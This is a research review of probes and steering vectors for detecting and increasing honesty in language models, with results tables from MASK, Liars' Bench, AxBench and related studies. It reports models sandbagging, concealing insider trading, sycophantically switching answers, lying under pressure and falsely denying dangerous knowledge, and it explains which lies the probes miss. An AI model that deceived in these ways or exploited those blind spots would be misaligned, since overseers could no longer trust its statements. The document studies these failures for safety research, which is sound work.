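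The detector identified lies well. About 75% of the time, tokens scored below 0.1 when the model was asked to lie and above 0.8 when it was asked to state facts, on a scale from 0 (dishonest) to 1 (honest). The detector also separated answers to 143 real questions from invented answers to unanswerable ones, such as what the ingredients of a "Grinmoss Potion" are. An invented answer isn't necessarily a lie, though, because the model may not represent it as false.

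It also fired on a great deal of honest text:

- **Fiction** set it off much more than factual writing did.
- **Correct code** set it off when the program printed "do as i say" ten times, but much less when it printed "hello world".
- **Simple arithmetic** set it off when Levy replaced "dollars" with the made-up word "qubiots".
- **Negative answers** set it off, so that "No" to "Do you like dogs?" looked dishonest and "Yes" didn't.

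Levy suggested that the detector responds whenever the model does something other than recall facts. Such false alarms matter because most replies are honest. If 10 replies in 1,000 are lies, a detector that catches 90% of lies and wrongly flags 10% of honest replies will flag 9 lies and 99 honest replies.

The results also varied between models. On Phi-3, the detector flagged lies the model was asked to tell, but not invented answers, fiction or reasoning. On Wizard-Vicuna 7B, it flagged reasoning and did not distinguish invented answers from real ones. Levy judged many of these patterns from small sets of prompts, so they are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does.

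Levy then tried to stop the false alarms on fiction by adding training pairs in which a piece of fiction replaced the honest statement. PCA and Roger's preferred method, the mean difference, both failed because the obvious differences between stories and short lies swamped the difference between facts and lies. Logistic regression learned both distinctions, though it still gave false alarms on code and reasoning. This directly supports Greenblatt's argument, because the labelled probe could still learn honesty when the pairs also varied in something else, while unsupervised PCA could not.

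*Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) partly solves the problem with negation by using one direction for truth and another for whether a sentence is affirmative or negative. Its classifier was 94% accurate both at telling true statements from false ones and at detecting lies in more realistic scenarios.

### Logistic probes on instructed pairs

In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, trained a probe on the RepE paper's honest and dishonest instructions. They replaced PCA with logistic regression, so they tested the paper's training data but not LAT. They also left out the last five tokens of each statement, so that the probe couldn't use the word that makes the statement true or false.

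*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain et al., 2026) reports that Apollo's probe achieved an AUROC above 0.96 on tests such as sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on an evaluation) and hiding insider trading. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen lie gets a higher dishonesty score than a randomly chosen honest reply. Guessing gives 0.5, a perfect detector gives 1, and a value below 0.5 means that honest replies tend to score higher than lies. In the four-text example above, (2, 0) ranks three of the four honest-dishonest pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 0.75.

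This was much stronger evidence than a few illustrated dialogues, because the model produced the deceptive replies itself in situations unlike the training data. But the probe sometimes flagged completely honest replies as deceptive.

Natarajan and colleagues applied the same method to Gemma 2 9B and ten sets of replies. They also wrote instructions aimed at 16 specific kinds of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and lying under pressure. The table gives the AUROC for five of the sets and the average for all ten.

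| Test | What the model does | Original instructions | Best targeted instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing game | Follows an instruction to mislead the user | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| MASK, disinformation | Produces false information | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| MASK, doubling down | Sticks to a lie when challenged | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Sandbagging | Deliberately underperforms | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| MASK, known facts | Contradicts a known fact under pressure | 0.374 | 0.697 |
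| Average of all ten | | 0.689 | 0.797 |

The original instructions worked almost perfectly for lies on request but were close to useless for sandbagging, although Apollo had reported success there with a different model. The targeted scores are somewhat optimistic because Natarajan and colleagues picked the best probe for each set after seeing the results. The choice wasn't arbitrary, though, since when they split each set in half, the same probe was best on both halves 45% of the time, compared with 6.25% by chance.

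Across 2,000 probes, the choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, compared with 2.7% for the layer and 2.5% for the set of facts. This supports Zou's emphasis on task design, although it applies just as much to a logistic probe as to LAT.

An example from Natarajan and colleagues is evidence against their conclusion that such probes detect an intent to deceive. They told the model to act as a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company's reputation, then asked about known software problems. The model answered truthfully, yet the probe with the original instructions flagged the answer as deceptive. We would expect this if the probe tracked whether the role called for lying rather than an intent to deceive.

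### Lies that the probes miss

Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues released Liars' Bench in November 2025 to test detectors on a wider range of lies. It sorts lies by the model's reason for lying and by what the lie is about. The detectors did especially badly on lies that can't be identified from the transcript alone.

In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) tested several kinds of probe on four parts of the benchmark, using Mistral Small 3.1. They trained the probes on labelled examples that included fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, and did not test LAT. The table gives AUROC for logistic regression at two depths in the network. The probe in the last column was trained on part of the same test and reads the activations after the question "Was your last response deceptive?".

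| What the model lies about | 20% depth | 66% depth | Trained on the test, 66% depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Itself, when told to convince the user | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| The user's gender, which it knows but keeps secret | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| The answer to a multiple-choice question, in a harmful context | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Whether it knows how to do something dangerous | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.95 |

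The last column shows that the activations contain information that separates these lies from honest replies, but a probe trained on other lies mostly fails to detect it. The mean difference was no better overall, and at the greater depth it scored 0.44 on the first kind of lie, where logistic regression scored 0.84. The two-direction approach from *Truth is Universal* scored 0.14 and 0.15 on the last kind.

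A score near 0.14 means that the probe consistently ranks the lies as more honest than the honest answers. Moustafa and colleagues take this to mean that the model represents a false denial of dangerous knowledge in the opposite way to a direct fabrication. A simpler possible explanation is that these lies resemble ordinary refusals, which Levy's detector often scored as honest. A probe with the same tendency would score the false denial as honest and might well score the honest admission as deceptive.

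Probes also do poorly at detecting sycophancy. Ying and colleagues recorded Llama-3.3-70B's answers to science and mathematics questions, then asked again with a note from a supposed expert who favoured a different answer. They counted a switch to the expert's answer as a lie. Logistic probes trained on definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics transferred well across those domains and to most existing honesty tests, but had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on sycophancy.

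The probes did equally badly, scoring 0.55, when the model was instructed to be dishonest but said something true. Ying and colleagues also count this as a lie because it defies what the user expects, though that label is debatable. A probe that tracked only literal truth would rank these cases backwards and score near 0, so 0.55 suggests that the probes weren't cleanly tracking truth either.

Training one probe on all the domains together restored good performance on each, so a general truth direction exists in the activations. That direction may have little to do with how the model generates text, because steering along it slightly reduced the model's preference for correct answers, while steering along the narrower directions increased it. The best direction for reading also differed from the best direction for control in the utility experiment.

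Like linear probes, fine-tuned models can generalize poorly to new kinds of lie. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) trained whole Gemma 3 models to answer whether they had lied. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie in the training data but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on new kinds. Simply asking a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, whether its own replies contained lies gave an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99.

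Hopkins and colleagues also found it hard to decide which replies were lies. When they had GPT-5 check their labels against full information, about 25% of the labels changed. A model that adopts a user's answer may be hiding what it believes, but its belief may also have changed or been uncertain from the start. Some of the lies that probes appear to miss may therefore not be lies.

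## Steering from 2024 to 2026: reliability, rival methods and honesty under pressure

Zou and colleagues reported most of their steering results as averages, such as the contrast vector's gain of up to 18.1 points on TruthfulQA. An average can rise even when steering makes many individual answers worse, and in 2024 researchers began to measure how often it does.

### Inputs that move the wrong way

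Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, tested 40 datasets of two-option questions. Most concern a model's personality or its behaviour as an assistant, and one comes from TruthfulQA. They steered Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat with the mean difference, a method related to LAT but not LAT itself.

For each question, they multiplied the vector by values from −1.5 to 1.5 and recorded how strongly the model preferred the answer that showed the target behaviour. A question's steerability is the slope of the straight line that best fits these points. Suppose multipliers of −1, 0 and 1 give preferences of 1, 2 and 3 on one question but 2.5, 2 and 1.5 on another. The slopes are 1 and −0.5, and their average is 0.25. This looks like a modest success, even though the vector had the opposite of the intended effect on the second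 question.

In several datasets, this happened on almost half of the inputs. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (Torop, Masoomi and Dy, 2026) gives the range in Tan and colleagues' results as 3% to 50%, depending on the model, dataset and layer.

Answer format explains some of the failures. On some datasets the steering vector worked better when the target answer was option A, and on others when it was option B, even though Tan and colleagues had balanced the letters in the training data. Free-form text has no option letters, so the exact failure rates may not apply to it.

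The vectors usually still worked when the prompt changed, but less well on average. They transferred best when the unsteered model behaved similarly under the old and new prompts. This is a problem because people mostly want to steer models toward behaviour they don't already show.

Rewriting the training prompts didn't solve the problem. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, compared seven types of prompt. All seven helped on average, but each often had the opposite effect on individual inputs, and none was clearly best.

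In the master's thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025, posted in 2026), Braun relates the failures to the geometry of the differences between training pairs. Suppose one behaviour's pairs give the differences (1, 0) and (1, 0), and another's give (1, 2) and (1, −2). Both have a mean difference of (1, 0), but that vector describes the individual pairs only in the first case. Braun measures this with cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The average similarity between the differences and their mean is 1 for the first behaviour and about 0.45 for the second.

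Across 36 datasets on Llama-2-7B-Chat, higher agreement was associated with stronger steering and fewer reversals. Steering was also more reliable when the positive and negative activations overlapped less along the vector. Braun concludes that steering fails when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour. The evidence is a correlation in one model, so it doesn't establish the cause, but researchers can quickly check agreement and overlap before they steer.

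### Vectors that detect a concept and suppress it

Torop and colleagues found in August 2026 that some vectors detect a concept very well, but adding them reliably makes the model express it less. One vector for wealth-seeking in Qwen 2.5 14B had an AUROC of 0.97 as a detector, yet the model's preference for wealth-seeking answers fell steadily as the vector's strength increased.

They found such inverted vectors in all 15 combinations of three models and five concepts, including truthfulness. They had searched for the clearest cases, so this doesn't show how common inversion is. The vectors were mean differences in the outputs of attention heads, the parts of a layer that carry information between tokens. LAT usually works on the activation of a whole layer. At that level, Tan and colleagues found reversals on only some inputs.

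A thermostat shows how inversion could arise. A high temperature reading goes with a warm room, but it also turns the heating off, so faking a high reading makes the room colder. Torop and colleagues found that adding an inverted vector usually shifted later attention heads as though the concept were absent. This shift distinguished inverted from regular vectors with 81% accuracy before the model had generated any text. They didn't establish that models contain circuits that work like the thermostat.

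They used it to correct inference-time intervention, a 2023 method that steers the attention heads whose vectors detect a concept best. Flipping the sign of the vectors that seemed inverted improved results in 27 of 30 experiments, by 0.9% to 138%. In Gemma 3 12B, steering toward truthfulness with the original method left the truthfulness score at 0.71, and steering away from it raised the score to 0.75. With the sign correction, the scores were 0.82 and 0.65, respectively.

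Zou and colleagues treated reading and control as separate questions that need separate experiments, and these results support that. But they count against a narrower assumption in LAT, that if a vector scores honest text higher, adding it will make the model more honest. A researcher has to check the steering vector's sign against the model's behaviour, or at least its later activations.

### AxBench: LAT against prompting and fine-tuning

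Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) ran the largest direct comparison of LAT with other methods, *AXBENCH*. They had a language model write texts containing each of 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. They gave each method 144 training examples per concept, then tested whether it could detect the concept in new texts and make Gemma-2-2B or Gemma-2-9B include it in answers to unrelated instructions.

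A language model gave each steered answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for how well it included the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a 0 on any of them makes the overall score 0. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
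| LoReFT, a light form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.741 |
| ReFT-r1, a vector trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| LAT | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| PCA on texts with the concept | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting was by far the best steering method. LAT was well behind the mean difference on both tasks, and even a classifier that only counted words detected concepts better than LAT, with an AUROC of 0.914. As in the utility experiment, the linear probe was good at detection but poor at steering.

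Wu and colleagues tested a plain version of LAT, though, which paired activations at random and used none of the prompt templates from Representation Engineering. Random pairing matters because it can leave in differences unrelated to the concept, such as topic. Suppose a concept moves the first number of an activation up or down by 1 and the topic moves the second up or down by 3. Two texts with the concept have activations (1, 3) and (1, −3), and two without it have (−1, 3) and (−1, −3). Subtracting texts on the same topic gives (2, 0) both times, so the topic cancels out.

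However, only two of the six possible pairs match on topic. If LAT uses all six and scales each difference to a length of 1, their mean square is about 0.37 along the concept's axis and 0.63 along the topic's, so PCA returns the topic's axis. Zou and colleagues also allowed random pairs for concepts, but relied on the template to make the concept stand out.

Two of Wu and colleagues' results fit this explanation. LAT scored only a little above plain PCA, and it did about as well when they gave it only texts that contained the concept. Its direction therefore depended little on the contrast between texts with and without the concept.

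AxBench is strong evidence against using LAT without careful prompts. It is much weaker evidence about honesty, which can't be judged by looking for a topic in the text, and it doesn't cover contrast vectors or LoRRA, the methods that produced the largest gains in Representation Engineering. The success of ReFT-r1 also shows that a single direction can steer much better when training optimises it for steering.

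### How MASK separates belief from statement

In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) built a test that measures honesty separately from accuracy, a distinction that TruthfulQA blurs. Four of them, including Dan Hendrycks, had also worked on the RepE paper, and Andy Zou advised on the MASK steering experiments.

Each of the 1,500 test items concerns a checkable fact, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. One prompt puts the model under pressure to say something false, for instance by asking it to write a press statement for someone who would benefit. Separate neutral prompts ask about the same fact three times, and yes-no facts get two further indirect questions. If the neutral answers agree, they count as the model's belief. The poverty rate was 11.4%, so the possible results include these:

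| Neutral answer | Statement under pressure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Above 5% | Above 5% | Accurate and honest |
| Above 5% | Not above 5% | Accurate belief, but a lie |
| Not above 5% | Not above 5% | Mistaken, but honest |
| Above 5% | Avoids the question | Evasive, not a lie |

A language model extracts the answers. When Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand, the automatic verdict agreed with theirs 86.4% of the time. They also asked GPT-4o, outside the pressured role, whether its earlier statements had been true. Its answers matched the benchmark's verdicts in 83.6% of the clear cases.

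Zou and colleagues suggested, based on TruthfulQA, that larger models may be less honest, and MASK provides somewhat better evidence for this. Across 27 models, training compute correlated with both more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) and more lying (0.60). The correlation with lying is partly because small models often have no consistent belief to contradict. It weakened when Ren and colleagues removed those cases, and disappeared when they also counted a model as honest only if it told no lie in ten attempts.

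They then compared LoRRA, the RepE paper's fine-tuning method, with a short instruction to respond honestly and truthfully. The gains below are in percentage points of the honesty score, which is 100% minus the share of lies.

| Model | Lies without intervention | Gain from LoRRA | Gain from honesty prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 21.5% | 6.6 | 12.2 |
| Llama-2-13B | 24.7% | 13.1 | 8.8 |

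On the larger model, LoRRA removed about half of the lies and the prompt about a third. On the smaller one, the prompt removed more than half and LoRRA less than a third. Ren and colleagues concluded that representation engineering may need better methods before it can robustly control lying.

On TruthfulQA, by contrast, telling the model to be truthful had not raised the standard score, so LoRRA's advantage over a prompt seemed much clearer. The honesty score also does not show what replaced the lies. Without any intervention, about half of the two models' results were neither honest statements nor lies, and a method that only made a model more evasive would still have raised its honesty score.

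### Later attempts to steer honesty

Before MASK, Ackerman (2024), in *Representation Tuning*, had made Llama-2-13b-chat more honest by adding honesty vectors, or less honest by subtracting them. Ackerman then trained the model to align its activations with those vectors, an idea close to LoRRA. This training had a stronger effect than adding the vectors while the model ran, and generalised better than fine-tuning on text alone.

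Góral, Winkels and Basart (2025) returned to a method close to LAT in *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models*. They ran PCA on the differences between honest and dishonest prompts and tested the resulting vectors on MASK. Steven Basart also co-wrote the RepE paper.

Their question was how to divide the steering among a model's layers. Instead of choosing one layer, they used a bell curve:

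strength at layer ℓ = exp(−(ℓ − μ)² / 2σ²)

Here μ is the layer with the strongest steering and σ sets how widely it spreads across layers. With μ = 16 and σ = 4, layer 16 gets a strength of 1, layers 12 and 20 get 0.61, and layers 8 and 24 get 0.14. The table gives MASK honesty in per cent for four of the seven models.

| Model | No steering | Best single layer | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.8 | not stated | 38.0 |
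| Mistral-7B | 18.9 | 40.7 | 32.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 27.0 | 24.4 | 33.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 23.4 | 20.9 | 30.1 |

The bell curve made all four models more honest, whereas single-layer steering made both Qwen models less honest. The bell curve also beat a LoRRA-style fine-tune on the two models where Góral and colleagues compared them. The low baselines suggest that their score is the share of openly honest answers, which Ren and colleagues had measured at 18.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. If so, the gains can't be explained by the models becoming more evasive.

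Góral and colleagues' results call for caution for two reasons. They tuned the settings on a quarter of MASK and then reported scores on the whole benchmark, which probably inflates the tuned methods' scores a little. They also don't mention flipping the signs of any differences before PCA. If their PCA subtracted the average difference, it could have removed much of the honesty direction, which might be one reason steering a single layer backfired.

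In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) report the largest gains. They wrote 50 scenarios in which a model has made a mistake, such as missing a security flaw, and a user asks about it. Llama-3.3-70B answered each one under an instruction to be honest and under an instruction to be dishonest. They derived the steering vector by logistic regression on the activations, so this tests honesty steering in general rather than LAT. The vector was close to the mean difference, with an average cosine similarity of 0.94.

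Logistic regression also gives a boundary between honest and dishonest activations, and two of the researchers' three methods change only the token activations on the dishonest side. The target method moves each of these to a fixed point on the honest side. The mirror method reflects them across the boundary. If the boundary is at 0, a score of −2 becomes 2 and a score of 1 stays the same. In practice, the researchers pushed the activations well past the mirror point.

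| Method | MASK honesty | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 53.6% | 82.2% |
| Plain addition | 77.1% | about 69% |
| Target | 81.2% | 65.8% |
| Mirror | 75.5% | 78.9% |

The target method improved honesty the most but lost 16 points on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, because it also moved many neutral tokens that fell on the dishonest side of the boundary. The mirror method kept most of the honesty gain and lost about 3 points, so it is the more useful method.

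Ren and colleagues found that this model did not lie in 55.1% of cases and was openly honest in 24.7%. The baseline of 53.6% is close to the first figure, so evasive answers probably count as honest here, and the scores aren't comparable with those of Góral and colleagues.

The same vector also worked outside MASK. In the game Among Us, where impostors win by deceiving the other players, steering the impostors towards honesty raised the other players' win rate from 49% to 95% with the target method and to 80% with the mirror method. Herbster and colleagues attribute the gains to honesty because they say neither method measurably reduces ability. But their MMLU result shows a loss with the target method, so the mirror method's 80% is safer evidence for their explanation.

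These MASK results lack a prompting baseline for Llama, so the gains don't yet show that steering beats asking for honesty. An honesty prompt had rivalled LoRRA on the Llama-2 models, and prompting won easily on AxBench. Steering could still be useful when someone else controls the prompt. In Herbster and colleagues' own scenarios, the model scored 24 out of 100 for honesty under a dishonest instruction, 62 to 77 when they added steering, and 93 under an honest instruction without steering.

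Fine-tuning is the other rival. In November 2025, Anthropic researchers, including Fabien Roger, who had debated LAT with Zou, compared honesty techniques on models that state things they believe to be false. According to the summary *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models*, general honesty fine-tuning raised honesty from 27% to 65%. Herbster and colleagues report that steering had only a weak effect in that comparison and cut dishonesty on MASK by 15%, compared with 60% for their own best method. They credit the difference largely to better training examples and a careful choice of layer. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested their vectors against prompting and fine-tuning on the same models.

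Researchers also lack an agreed way to measure the side effects of steering. Herbster and colleagues cite a 2025 survey of representation engineering by Bartoszcze and colleagues that identifies evaluating fluency as a key open challenge. But measuring fluency alone would miss some of these side effects. In Herbster and colleagues' honesty scenarios, text steered with the target method still scored 87 out of 100 for coherence, compared with 95 for the honest baseline, which gave little indication that the model had lost 16 points on MMLU.
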